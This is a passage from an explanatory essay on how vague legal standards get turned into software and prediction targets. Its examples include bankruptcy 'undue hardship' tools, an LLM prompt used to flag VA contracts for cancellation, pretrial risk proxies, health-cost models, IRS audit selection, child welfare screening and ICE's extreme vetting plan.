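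The mixed team that succeeded divided the work less strictly. The law student read court decisions aloud, asked what each program file did, and eventually wrote instructions that looked almost like code. Two computer scientists built the other correct tool, after disagreeing about the text until one of them looked it up on a consumer law website. In both teams, the partners questioned each other's understanding of the law. That may matter more than having a lawyer on the team, though two teams are too few to be sure.

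The excerpt also contains a standard. Bankruptcy can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship," a phrase Congress left the courts to define. Most federal courts use the Brunner test, which requires debtors to prove that they could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to continue, and that they have made a good-faith effort to repay. Other courts use a more lenient test that weighs all the circumstances.

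None of the nine teams without a law student recognized "undue hardship" as ambiguous. Six built tools that asked users whether repayment would be an undue hardship, which was the question users wanted answered. Two copied a definition from disability law, where the phrase concerns employers. The last team left the phrase out, so its tool treated student loans as debts that bankruptcy could never cancel.

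All six law students saw the problem. One told users to consult a lawyer, but the other five made the standard more precise, which also made it stricter. Many replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have canceled loans for people above it. Another tool asked whether users would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities." Judges have allowed debtors more than that, including small pleasures such as television or a pet.

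The law students did this because they thought computers needed clear categories. Escher and colleagues ask whether turning vague law into software usually makes it harsher. Nebraska's list of diagnosis codes, which exempts some people who can work, suggests that it does not always do so. Builders may favor whatever is easiest to measure. In the bankruptcy experiment that was a poverty line, which hurt debtors, and in Nebraska it was a diagnosis, which helped patients.

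Afterwards, Escher and colleagues asked participants whether court clerks without legal training could use the tools to decide real cases. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists said yes, and none of the six law students did. A computer scientist could consider a tool ready for real cases even when it misread the law.

These were students working for an afternoon, and a company that has refined its tax software for twenty years should do better. But Albiston and colleagues describe research which found that many legal problems in commercial software also arise because developers don't know about their obligations or are confused by them, partly because companies see compliance as a job for lawyers, not engineers.

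### A prompt in place of rules

A programmer who doesn't know what "undue hardship" means has to do something about it, such as ask the user, find a definition or leave the phrase out. A builder using a language model can copy the phrase into a prompt and get an answer for every case. The model supplies the meaning in each case, and nobody has to write down a definition.

In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia used this approach to review contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics. President Trump had ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days, and the VA had about 76,000. Lavingia was a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran, and had no experience in health care or government. He started on March 17 and wrote the first version of his tool the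 next day, with help from AI. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, obtained the code and published its findings that June.

The tool used older, general-purpose OpenAI models because the VA already had those under contract. A model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, then decided whether the contract was "munchable," Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. In both steps, it received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or roughly 2,500 words. Other OpenAI models could take more than 50 times as much text.

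The main instruction was to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. ProPublica published excerpts from the prompt with comments from experts, who found many terms that it left undefined or only partly defined:

- It did not define "core medical/benefits" or explain what made a consultant "necessary."
- It singled out contracts related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) without defining DEI.
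- It gave examples of "direct patient care," but left the model to judge which equipment was "critical" and which treatments had "proven efficacy."
- It asked whether prices were "reasonable" without giving any prices to compare them with.
- In one place, it told the model to distinguish between two types of services without saying which type to keep.

The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Nearly all of its explanations mentioned some form of "direct patient care," and about a third stated that VA employees could do the work themselves.

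Several contracts for internet service were on the list. One of the model's explanations described internet service as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care." An administrator who wanted to protect patient care would not cancel it, because a hospital can hardly run without the internet. The model's reading of "direct," the word in the prompt, was defensible, but the word was a poor description of what the VA needed to keep.

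The model's explanations revealed little about how it understood "direct patient care." Saying that a contract does not involve direct patient care only repeats the prompt's wording, just as the bankruptcy tools repeated the legal standard by asking users whether they had an undue hardship. In one more detailed but worse explanation, the model called a set of services "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" but flagged the contract anyway because it considered the work administrative.

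Another contract paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients who cannot move themselves. The model had marked every field "not found." It flagged the contract because it had found no evidence of essential medical work, and assumed that the services were administrative. But the contract described the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients."

Here the model's output determined who bore the burden of proof. A caseworker given an empty file would normally ask for the missing records. CMS's Medicaid rule, for example, does not let states count missing claims against a person. Lavingia could have added a similar instruction, or a third answer such as "not enough information," in one line.

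### Corrections in one direction

Some errors occurred because the models were weak and were given only short excerpts. The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Accurate figures were already available in a public database. A newer model that read whole contracts would probably get the amounts right and identify what the ceiling lifts were for, but it would still have to guess whether "directly" covered internet service.

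The prompt listed tasks that VA staff could supposedly take over easily, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts for that reason. But the VA had a hiring freeze. Lavingia told ProPublica that he did not want to cut contracts if that would make the VA less efficient or force it to hire many people. The prompt did not include this sensible exception.

People also changed the prompt as they saw its results. Lavingia recalled that one section probably followed a complaint from someone at DOGE that the tool was not aggressive enough. According to ProPublica, all the clarifications that responded to past errors dealt with cases in which the model had flagged too few contracts. If people correct a standard only for flagging too little, each correction will make it broader, whatever its words originally meant.

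Lavingia said he knew that other people would check the list, and that the VA canceled nothing "without human review." He blamed the errors partly on a lack of time and proper tools. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA called the exercise "a commonsense precedent" and said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

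It is hard to judge that review without knowing what the reviewers decided about each of the 2,000 flagged contracts, and why. VA employees described having only a few hours to defend some contracts, and one internal email limited each defense to 255 characters, but this was before Lavingia's tool existed. ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on his list that the VA had since canceled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in developing cancer treatments. Reviewers may have had their own reasons for canceling them. According to ProPublica, Democrats on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee counted 655 canceled contracts across the department, and lawmakers complained that the VA's own lists were incomplete and full of errors.

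Lavingia also published a version of the code, with Musk's approval. Some VA contractors read it and wrote to ask how to keep their contracts, or why they had lost them. Most government software is less open than this, and an English prompt is easier to read than a program. But a contractor who read "direct patient care" could not have known that the model would exclude ceiling lifts until someone ran it and looked at the answers.

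A builder can check for different readings before anyone relies on the results. Lavingia could have run 100 contracts through the model twice, asking first whether each one directly supported patient care and then whether the VA could treat patients safely without it. The internet contracts would probably have changed classification between the two runs. He could then have shown them to a hospital administrator and asked which question the VA meant. The 52 speeding programs exposed this kind of disagreement because 52 people had written them. One model with one prompt gives only one reading, so the builder has to look for others.

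## Choosing a recorded outcome to stand for the legal standard

A builder who trains a model on past cases has to pick a target variable for it to predict. Sometimes this is easy. People roughly agree on which emails are spam, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out, so a spam filter can learn from emails that users have marked. But courts don't record which defendants were dangerous. They do record new arrests, and a builder who uses those as the target variable is defining a dangerous defendant as one who is arrested again.

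*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists similar substitutions, such as using the cost of care to represent medical need, loan default to represent creditworthiness, and supervisors' reviews to represent job performance. A doctor or manager would consider the broader trait, while the model predicts only the recorded outcome.

### Flight, danger and the records courts keep

Before a trial, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home. The United States Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024) lists a "serious risk that such person will flee" as one ground for a detention hearing. After the hearing, the judge must order detention if no conditions of release will reasonably assure the person's appearance in court and the safety of the community. The law does not define flight or danger.

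Many state and local courts, which apply similar laws, use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool developed by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. It uses nine factors, such as age and past convictions, to estimate the chances of three events. APPR, a project that helps courts use the tool, defines each event in its *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022).

| Event | What counts | What it adds to flight or danger | What it misses |
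|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | Missing at least one hearing before the case ends, if the court responds with a warrant, summons or similar | People who forgot or had no ride | Absences that the court ignored |
| New criminal arrest | Any arrest during release for an offense that can carry jail time | Innocent people; minor offenses | Crimes that led to no arrest |
| New violent criminal arrest | An arrest during release for an offense on a local list of violent crimes | Innocent people | Threats; violence that nobody reported |

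Risk tools count a failure to appear the same way whether the defendant left the country to avoid trial or mixed up the date. Lauryn Gouldin's law review article *Defining Flight Risk* separates three groups that these tools combine: people who flee the jurisdiction, people who stay nearby but persistently avoid court, and people whose absences are easier to prevent and cheaper to deal with.

Few people who miss court seem to have fled. In the 75 largest US counties in 2009, 17% of released felony defendants missed at least one court date, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Felony Defendants in Large Urban Counties, 2009* (2013). Of all those released, 13% missed court but returned within a year, and 3% were still missing after a year. These figures don't measure flight exactly, since police may have caught some people who fled, and some of the missing may never have left town.

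*Court Nonappearance and New Case Filings* (Kennedy, Blair and Wosje, 2022) reports that people commonly miss court because they forget the date, lose the notice, or have trouble with transport or childcare. When New York City redesigned its summons form to make the date and place easier to see, failures to appear fell by 13%. The drop probably did not come from people who had decided to flee, because a clearer form would hardly stop them.

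The choice of proxy can also change who looks risky. In the 2009 figures, 22% of people charged with drug offenses other than trafficking missed court, compared with 16% of people charged with forgery. But 4% of the drug group were still missing after a year, compared with 5% of the forgery group. A one-point gap is too small to prove much, but it shows how ranking groups by missed court dates could produce a different order than ranking them by flight.

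The PSA also uses past absences to predict new ones, so it needs a rule for which past absences count. According to the manual, an absence counts even if the person says they were in the hospital, and even if no record confirms that they received the summons. Staff can tell the judge about the hospital stay, but this does not change the PSA score. An absence does not count if the court recalled the warrant the same day. The State of Indiana's *Pretrial Outcome Performance Measures* includes recalled warrants in its definition of a failure to appear, without the same-day exception.

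Illinois has written part of Gouldin's distinction into law. *725 ILCS 5/110-1* defines "willful flight" as intentional conduct meant to thwart the judicial process and avoid prosecution. Under the statute, isolated missed court dates alone are not evidence of a risk of willful flight. A builder in Illinois who trained a model on single missed court dates and labeled its output "risk of willful flight" would contradict the statute.

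New arrests are no better a measure of danger. Of the defendants released in 2009, 16% were arrested again before their cases ended, about half of them for a felony. Fewer than 2% faced a new violent charge, according to Kennedy and colleagues. They also report that about half of new felony filings and 37% of new misdemeanor filings in New York State led to a conviction. A dropped charge does not prove innocence, but the PSA's arrest outcomes count it the same as a conviction.

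Minor arrests have some relevance because federal law forbids people on release to commit any crime. But the judge also has to weigh the "nature and seriousness of the danger," and a shoplifting arrest is weak evidence of serious danger. The PSA's separate score for violent arrests is closer to the legal standard.

The federal test depends on whether a curfew or electronic monitoring would have been enough to prevent harm, but no arrest record can show this. Arrest records show only how people behaved under the conditions a court actually set, not how the people it kept in jail would have behaved if released.

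A local test of a tool has the same problems if it uses the same outcomes. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) checked the PSA against failures to appear and new arrests in 4,570 South Dakota cases. A test like this can show that the scores predict missed court dates in Pennington County, but not that they predict flight.

### Many definitions of recidivism

Judges and parole boards also use predictions of recidivism, which roughly means committing another crime. Greene and colleagues found that recidivism has no generally accepted legal definition. Each definition needs a starting point, a later event that counts as recidivism, and a time limit. They list four starting points (a crime, arrest, conviction or incarceration), three later events (arrest, conviction or incarceration) and three time limits (two, three or five years). These options give 36 possible definitions,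 and there are more if definitions also differ on whether misdemeanors or arrests in other states count.

Minnesota's MnSTARR tool predicts a new conviction within four years of release from prison. In its 2016 study of the COMPAS tool, ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years and left out minor offenses. Someone who is not arrested for two years, then commits a burglary and is convicted in the third, would count as a failure under Minnesota's definition and a success under ProPublica's.

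When the outcome is a new crime within a set time limit, a longer limit counts more people as reoffenders. Greene and colleagues cite research on a tool for predicting violence, in which 15% of people had committed a new violent crime within 3.5 years, 31% within six years and 43% within ten. The tool's performance measures also changed greatly with the time limit. A judge would probably react differently to a 43% risk than to a 15% risk, though both could describe the same person.

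Replacing arrest with conviction removes many innocent people from the count, but it also removes guilty people who were never prosecuted. Greene and colleagues suggest that rich defendants with expensive lawyers may avoid conviction more often, so using conviction may favor them. Greene and colleagues also cite an estimate that only about 2% of crimes in the UK ever reach sentencing.

### The mathematics of an imperfect record

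Let Z be the legal trait, with Z = 1 if a person really has it, and let Y be the recorded outcome, with Y = 1 if the record shows it. Let x be the information the model has about the case. Then:

P(Y=1|x) = P(Z=1|x)·a(x) + (1 − P(Z=1|x))·b(x)

Here a(x) is the chance that someone who has the trait is recorded as having it, and b(x) is the chance that someone without the trait is recorded as having it. The first term of the sum covers people correctly recorded as having the trait, and the second covers people wrongly recorded as having it.

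Suppose 20% of the people in each of two districts, North and South, commit a crime in a given year. Police never arrest anyone innocent, so b = 0, but they patrol North more heavily.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People who commit a crime | 20% | 20% |
| Share of them who enter the record | 50% | 25% |
| Recorded rate | 10% | 5% |

A perfect predictor of Y would rate people in North as twice as risky as people in South, though the true rates are the same. More data would only bring an imperfect model's estimates closer to the recorded rates of 10% and 5%, and the model would appear accurate when tested against arrest records. If the true rate in South were 30%, its recorded rate would be 7.5%, so South would still look safer than North even though its true rate was higher.

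Missed court dates have the opposite problem, because b is large. Suppose, as a rough guess, that the 3% of defendants still missing after a year all fled and nobody else did. Then a = 1, and b must be about 14% to produce the recorded rate of 17%, since 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.144 is about 0.17. Under that assumption, more than four-fifths of the defendants with Y = 1 did not flee, so a model trained on these records would mostly predict who forgets court dates or has trouble getting there.

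The formula also shows when a flawed proxy can still put people in the right order. If a and b are the same for everyone, and a is larger than b, then:

P(Y=1|x) = b + (a − b)·P(Z=1|x)

If police recorded half of all crimes everywhere and never arrested an innocent person, every score would be half the true probability, but the ranking would be correct because the recorded probability would rise whenever the true one did. Errors distort a ranking when they vary between people or places, as in North and South.

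If a builder knew a and b for each group, they could work backward to the true probability:

P(Z=1|x) = (P(Y=1|x) − b(x)) / (a(x) − b(x))

But the arrest records do not contain a and b. A recorded rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 20% with half of cases recorded, or a true rate of 40% with a quarter recorded. The builder needs outside evidence, such as a survey that asks people whether they were victims of crime. Without it, the builder can try several plausible values for a and b and see whether the conclusion changes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends this kind of check, called a sensitivity analysis.

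Using the scores can make the distortion worse. If the city responds by sending more officers to North, they might record 75% of its crimes instead of 50%. The recorded rate would rise to 15% without any change in crime, and a model trained on the new records would rate North as three times as risky as South.

### Medical costs and medical need

The same thing can happen when the recorded outcome is an amount instead of a yes or no. Many US hospitals run programs that give extra help to patients with complex health needs. One widely used commercial model identified these patients by predicting how much each person's care would cost.

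Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied the model's scores for about 6,100 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large hospital. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, since Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had less access to care.

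Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

A better target was available here because health is easier to measure than crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* contrasts true criminal behavior, which nobody can fully observe, with detailed health needs, which someone could assess without practical barriers. The count of illnesses is still a proxy, since a person who cannot afford to see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, but it is much closer to need than cost is. Cost can also mislead because, as Guerdan and colleagues point out, a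 treatment program can raise a patient's costs while improving their health.

A later federal civil rights rule required health providers, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use race, sex, age or certain other traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. That search could have missed the cost model because it did not use race as an input. The rule also bans discrimination through decision tools in general, but a hospital would have to check what a tool predicts to find discrimination that comes from the choice of target.

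### Which unpaid taxes to look for

Even an accurately recorded outcome can be the wrong target. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* gives the example of an employer that defines good workers as those who are rarely late. Even with perfect records of lateness, the employer may put poorer people at a disadvantage, since they may be better at the job but live farther away and depend on unreliable transport.

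The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audits a random sample of returns, so it has fairly good evidence of who underpays and by how much. A builder working on tax audits still faces a similar choice, whether to predict the chance that someone underpaid or how much they underpaid.

Suppose one taxpayer has a 90% chance of owing another $500, and a second has a 30% chance of owing another $50,000. A model that predicts the chance of underpayment would rank the first taxpayer higher, but a model that predicts the amount would rank the second higher, because the second's expected underpayment is $15,000 and the first's is $450.

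Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, compared the two approaches using IRS data from 2010 to 2014. Predicting the amount both brought in more revenue and moved audits substantially toward people with high incomes. The comparison becomes more complicated when audit costs are included, because wealthy people's returns take more work to examine. The researchers warned that focusing narrowly on revenue per dollar spent could shift audits away from high earners again.

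The choice of target also affected racial disparities. The IRS does not record race, so *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated it from names and addresses, and found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap came from audits of people claiming the earned income tax credit, which supports low-paid workers. In the paper's simulations, choosing returns by total underreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Trying to minimize audits that found nothing tended to widen the gap.

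There is a reasonable case for avoiding audits that find nothing, since each one takes up an honest person's time and worries them. But an agency whose main aim is to recover unpaid tax should care about how much each audit finds. The tax code determines what each person owes, but not how to weigh these aims. In September 2023 the IRS told Congress that it would change how it selected these audits and substantially reduce the number focused on the earned income credit and certain other credits. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study of racial disparities in 2025.

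### Child neglect in Allegheny County

In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Andrus and Gilbert (2019), in *Towards a Just Theory of Measurement*, explain that abuse and neglect are hard to confirm unless a child dies or nearly dies, and that there are too few of those cases to train a model on. The tool instead predicted whether someone would report the family again and whether the county would place the child in foster care.

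Both outcomes depend on what other people do. A second report requires someone to call, and a hostile neighbor may call about a safe home. Caseworkers and a court decide on foster placement, so a model trained on placements learns to predict what the child welfare system tends to do, including its mistakes. Andrus and Gilbert also warn that the families most in need of help may be invisible to the county. In a 2018 revision, the county stopped predicting repeat reports but continued to predict placement.

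According to Coston and colleagues, the tool's developers defended placement against this criticism as a reasonable proxy for harm by comparing the placement scores with hospital records. They found that children with higher scores were more likely to need hospital or emergency care for an injury. This is better evidence than another test against placement records, because the caseworkers whose decisions trained the model did not produce the hospital records.

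But the hospital check probably works better for violence than for neglect. A child left alone or without enough food may be badly neglected and never go to the hospital with an injury. The check also does not show whether the scores miss neglect more often in some groups of families than in others.

Later, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that following the tool alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation. The gap was 9 points in the decisions workers made with the tool. The smaller gap does not prove that these decisions were more accurate, since nobody knows the true rate of neglect in each group. But workers can correct a score using details they hear on the phone that are missing from the county's databases.

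### How teams settle on a target

Choosing a target can take several steps, as Passi and Barocas saw at a company they call CarCorp. It sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. These contacts, or leads, varied in quality, and CarCorp wanted to send dealers better ones.

The team first defined a good lead as a person whom a particular dealer would finance. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, so the team did not have enough data to predict them. The team turned to credit scores, which strongly affect those decisions. Under a privacy law, the company could not get exact scores without each person's consent. It had approximate ranges for only about 10% of leads, and those ranges overlapped. Business analysts then pointed out that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team made "credit score above 500"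 the target. The best models did only slightly better than a coin flip, and the company eventually stopped the project.

Each step made sense given the available data, and the team still described its goal as better leads. But a borrower with a credit score of 480 might have reached a dealer who had lent to similar people under the first version, while under the last, probably no dealer would have seen that borrower's details. The first version was not clearly fairer, though, because it would have repeated any bias in the dealers' past decisions.

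*Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) suggests that data scientists commonly improvise when they choose a measurable target to stand for a vague idea. It draws on interviews with 15 data scientists in education and health care, who worked with ideas such as the "authenticity" of a student's writing. They wanted a target to be valid, but also simple, predictable, portable to other settings and feasible with the time and resources they had. If a model could not predict one target well, they sometimes replaced it with another.

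A company can usually replace its own goal with one that is easier to predict. A team building a score under a statute has less freedom, because changing the outcome being predicted doesn't change the legal question. When that question is whether a defendant will flee, for example, a team that cares about predictability will tend to choose missed court dates, because they are common and easy to count, while flight is rare and hard to identify in the records. If the team wrote down each substitution and the reason for it, a judge or agency could at least see how it chose the outcome.

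Builders can also test a finished model for signs that it has learned the wrong thing. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's predictions fit its intended target better than they fit a sensitive attribute, such as race. A model that fails this test has a serious problem, but one that passes could still have a bad target, since someone has to supply the outcomes that the test counts as correct.

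### Whether a flawed proxy can still beat human judgment

Supporters of these tools often admit that the proxies are imperfect, but argue that people do worse without the tools. Judges also rely on proxies. They look at the same lists of arrests and missed court dates, and usually learn that they released the wrong person only when police arrest that person again. Guerdan and colleagues cite a long line of research in which statistical predictions outperformed experts on many tasks.

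In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared a model with judges' bail decisions in New York City, where judges could legally consider only the risk of flight. They estimated that following the model could have reduced failures to appear by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 42% without increasing failures to appear.

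These benefits are large, but the study scored both the judges and the model mainly on missed court dates. A judge who releases a forgetful father and jails a man who has just bought a one-way ticket abroad may do badly on that measure while applying the law correctly. The model also did better than the judges on other recorded outcomes, including arrests for violent crime, which makes it less likely that the judges were simply pursuing some other goal, although those outcomes also have gaps.

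A fairer comparison would use an outcome that played no part in building the tool. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in Colorado of a tool that, like Allegheny's, predicted foster placement. When child welfare workers could see its scores, hospital visits for children's injuries fell by roughly 30%. The workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores, and the researchers suggest that having the scores let them pay more attention to other information. The trial is good evidence for giving workers a score based on a flawed proxy, but it did not test basing decisions on the score alone.

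The case for a flawed proxy also depends on the kind of errors it makes. If police miss the same share of crimes everywhere, the model can still rank people correctly, and it may well do better than a tired or inconsistent judge. But if police record twice the share of crimes in one district that they do elsewhere, the model will repeat the same mistake in every case from that district. Judges also make mistakes, but these vary from judge to judge, and a defendant's lawyer can argue with the judge.

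Sometimes a prediction is useful but the court uses it for the wrong decision. A high predicted risk of missing court is a good reason to text someone the day before the hearing or arrange a ride, but a much weaker reason to keep them in jail, because most people who miss court come back.

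## Predicting traits that the law never defined

In 2017 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that investigates and deports people who break immigration law, wanted contractors for its Extreme Vetting Initiative to estimate each visa applicant's probability of becoming a "positively contributing member of society." No set of facts could confirm such a prediction. Predictions of flight are different because someone who knew all the facts could say which defendants had fled, even though missed court dates are a poor record of it.

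### Where the phrase came from

A week after taking office, President Trump issued his first travel ban, *Executive Order 13769* (2017), which suspended entry for citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries. He also told four senior officials to create a uniform screening program to verify applicants' identities, detect an intent to commit crimes or terrorism, and evaluate how likely applicants were to contribute positively to society and to the national interest.

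Trump did not define a positive contribution or ask for a count of immigrants who had made one, and it is hard to say what officials would have counted. He did tell the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, to publish regular counts of foreign nationals who had faced terrorism charges or committed violence against women. Those counts would have given a builder an incomplete set of recorded cases of danger.

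Federal courts blocked the order, and Trump replaced it in March. The new version still called for a way to detect people who might commit violent or criminal acts, but it left out the phrase about contributing, as 56 civil rights groups and other organizations noted in a letter on the Brennan Center's website (2017). ICE still included the phrase in its statement of objectives that June.

### What ICE asked companies to build

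In July ICE invited technology companies to a hotel in Arlington, Virginia, to hear about the project, and added a second day because so many wanted to come. IBM, Deloitte and LexisNexis sent people, according to The Intercept's *These Are the Technology Firms Lining Up to Build Trump's "Extreme Vetting" Program* (2017). The contractor would search government databases and anything public online, including blogs, academic websites and social media. ICE's *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Presentation* (2017) described a system that would automate manual vetting, make "determinations via automation" about which information was worth acting on, and keep checking visitors after they arrived.

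ICE already had a simpler system called PATRIOT, which compared visa applications with DHS records and sent the State Department a green or red light. A red light meant that DHS might hold damaging information about the applicant. An agent could then open the record and check whether it was true and about the right person. An agent could not check a prediction of what an applicant will contribute to society ten years from now, because no record of it exists yet.

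In *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Q&A July 18, 2017* (2017), ICE also answered written questions from companies. It defined "large volumes" as more than 1.5 million records a year. It defined "high speed" as providing results in "the most efficient and expedient time frame," which an engineer can't test. When a company asked what "value-added information" ICE needed, the agency replied that it was "seeking recommendations from Industry." No company in the Q&A asked what a positively contributing member of society was.

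ICE did set one firm number, requiring the contractor to generate at least 10,000 investigative leads a year. At the time, the ICE unit in charge was reviewing over a million leads a year and sending about 8,400 cases to field offices. Even if only 2,000 people deserved an investigation in a given year, the contractor would have had to name 8,000 more.

### The case for vetting

Trump opened his order with the attacks of September 11, 2001, arguing that State Department policy had kept consular officers from properly examining the visa applications of several of the 19 attackers, who murdered nearly 3,000 people. One missed attacker can do enormous harm, so a government may reasonably put many innocent people through an extra interview to find that person.

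Congress had also wanted security checks on visas long before Trump took office. In its overview *Extreme Vetting-Visa Security Program-PATRIOT* (2019), ICE traces its authority for them to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Obama administration began asking some travelers for their social media names in 2016, as Patel (2017) recounts in *Extreme Vetting by Algorithm*, an essay that otherwise criticizes the initiative.

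The State Department received 35,000 to 50,000 applications for temporary visas a day, and ICE agents abroad had been entering some of the data by hand. With that workload, software that searches records faster is useful, whatever one thinks of the rest of the plan.

ICE told companies that private businesses already looked for outliers and possible causes of risk, and that it wanted to do the same for national security. But ICE would get much less feedback on its predictions than many businesses do. A credit card company that blocks a strange purchase usually finds out from the cardholder within days whether it was right. ICE would rarely find out whether someone it turned away had been planning an attack, and could never find out whether that person would have contributed positively.

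### A very accurate test for a very rare threat

On November 16, 2017, 54 technology experts wrote to the acting Secretary of Homeland Security to oppose the plan. One of their objections was that terrorism is too rare to predict well. In a passage that The Daily Beast quoted, they wrote that any model, however good, would wrongly flag a great many innocent people.

Suppose the government screens 10 million people, of whom 100 are real threats. Its test flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else.

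| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Innocent people | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

Only about one in 1,000 flagged people is a threat. In general, let p be the share of people who are threats, s the share of threats that the test flags, and f the share of innocent people that it flags. Then:

P(threat | flagged) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is 0.00001, s is 0.99 and f is 0.01, so only about 0.001 of the flagged people, or one in 1,000, would be real threats. For half of them to be real threats, f would have to fall to about 0.00001, or one mistake for every 100,000 innocent people. Overall accuracy is useless here because a program that cleared everybody would catch no threats and still be right 99.999% of the time.

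The example also assumes far more terrorists than past visa data suggests, which makes the test look better than it would in practice. Patel cites a Cato Institute study which found that, over forty years, the United States issued 7.38 million visas for each one it issued to a terrorist. At that rate, 10 million visas would include one or two terrorists instead of 100. Anyone building a model would also have very few past cases to train it on.

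A supporter of vetting can reply that a flag only leads to a second look. This is a good reply if the second look uses different evidence. An equally accurate second test, with errors independent of the first test's, would cut the flagged innocent people from about 100,000 to 1,000 while keeping 98 of the threats. A third such test would leave about 10 innocent people and 97 threats.

A second check often repeats the first one's mistake. Patel describes a British tourist who posted that he was going to "destroy America," apparently slang for partying. US agents detained him and his companion overnight at the Los Angeles airport. A second program could easily have flagged the same post again, and in this case people also took it seriously.

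Rarity matters less for ordinary crime. If 1% of a million people were going to commit a crime, the same 99% test would flag 9,900 of them and 9,900 other people. But nobody has a test for future crime that comes close to 99%. With a test that correctly classified 80% of future offenders and 80% of everyone else, the government would flag 8,000 future offenders and 198,000 other people.

### Accuracy with nothing to check against

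This arithmetic assumes that 100 threats exist, even if nobody knows who they are. In principle, someone could wait and count the attacks. Even that isn't possible for the other half of ICE's request.

A tester calculates a model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with the correct answers. When a trait such as "contributes positively to society" has no definition, no past case has a correct label, so the model's accuracy can't be estimated. Victim surveys can help fill in unreported crimes, but no survey could identify who contributes positively to society, because interviewers would have no agreed question to ask.

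The 54 experts told DHS that no computational method could provide "reliable or objective assessments" of the traits ICE wanted to measure, and that developers would have to use proxies instead. In their own letter, the 56 groups suggested that these proxies might be a person's income or the "tone" of their social media posts. Rachel Levinson-Waldman, a Brennan Center lawyer who helped organize both letters, told The Daily Beast that an algorithm for finding witches would flag "a whole bunch of people who have cats and brooms."

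The choice of proxy would also determine how accurate the model appeared. The table below shows five invented applicants and three labels that a builder might use for "contributes positively."

| Applicant | Officers approved a past application | Earns over $50,000 | Has not criticized the US government online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who earns $180,000 and attacks US foreign policy | Yes | Yes | No |
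| Home-care aide who earns $30,000 | No | No | Yes |
| Grandmother who would look after her grandchildren | No | No | Yes |
| Investor who earns $500,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Student who writes about police violence | Yes | No | No |

A model that predicted income perfectly would be 100% accurate when scored against the income label, 80% against the officers' decisions and 40% against the applicants' opinions, even though its output is the same each time. Adding a million more applicants would make each percentage more precise but wouldn't show which label is right.

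### What the model would learn from each label

Officers' past decisions are the easiest labels to collect, because nearly every application ends in one. But consular officers often refuse visitors because they doubt the person will go home. A model trained on those refusals would largely learn who looks likely to overstay, along with any prejudices the officers had. Even perfectly fair decisions would be the wrong training data, because the officers were answering a different legal question.

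If the label were income, the model would learn to predict it from education, occupation, age and wages in the applicant's home country. It would rate the aide and the grandmother near the bottom, although the families they look after might rate them at the top. A government can still openly favor people with certain skills. Canada, for example, ranks many skilled workers by a published formula that gives points for age, education, language and work experience. Applicants can check their points, and officials don't need to claim that the total measures what a person will contribute to society.

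Opinions are the most awkward trait to label, because someone first has to read thousands of posts and mark each one as acceptable or hostile. A model trained on those labels would learn the readers' politics. It would have little data on people who rarely post, and it could misinterpret posts by people who post more often. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them."

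Current language models translate and recognize jokes far better than the tools of 2017 did, so that part of the objection is weaker now. But even if a model interpreted every post correctly, someone would still have to decide whether criticizing a war makes a person a worse member of society.

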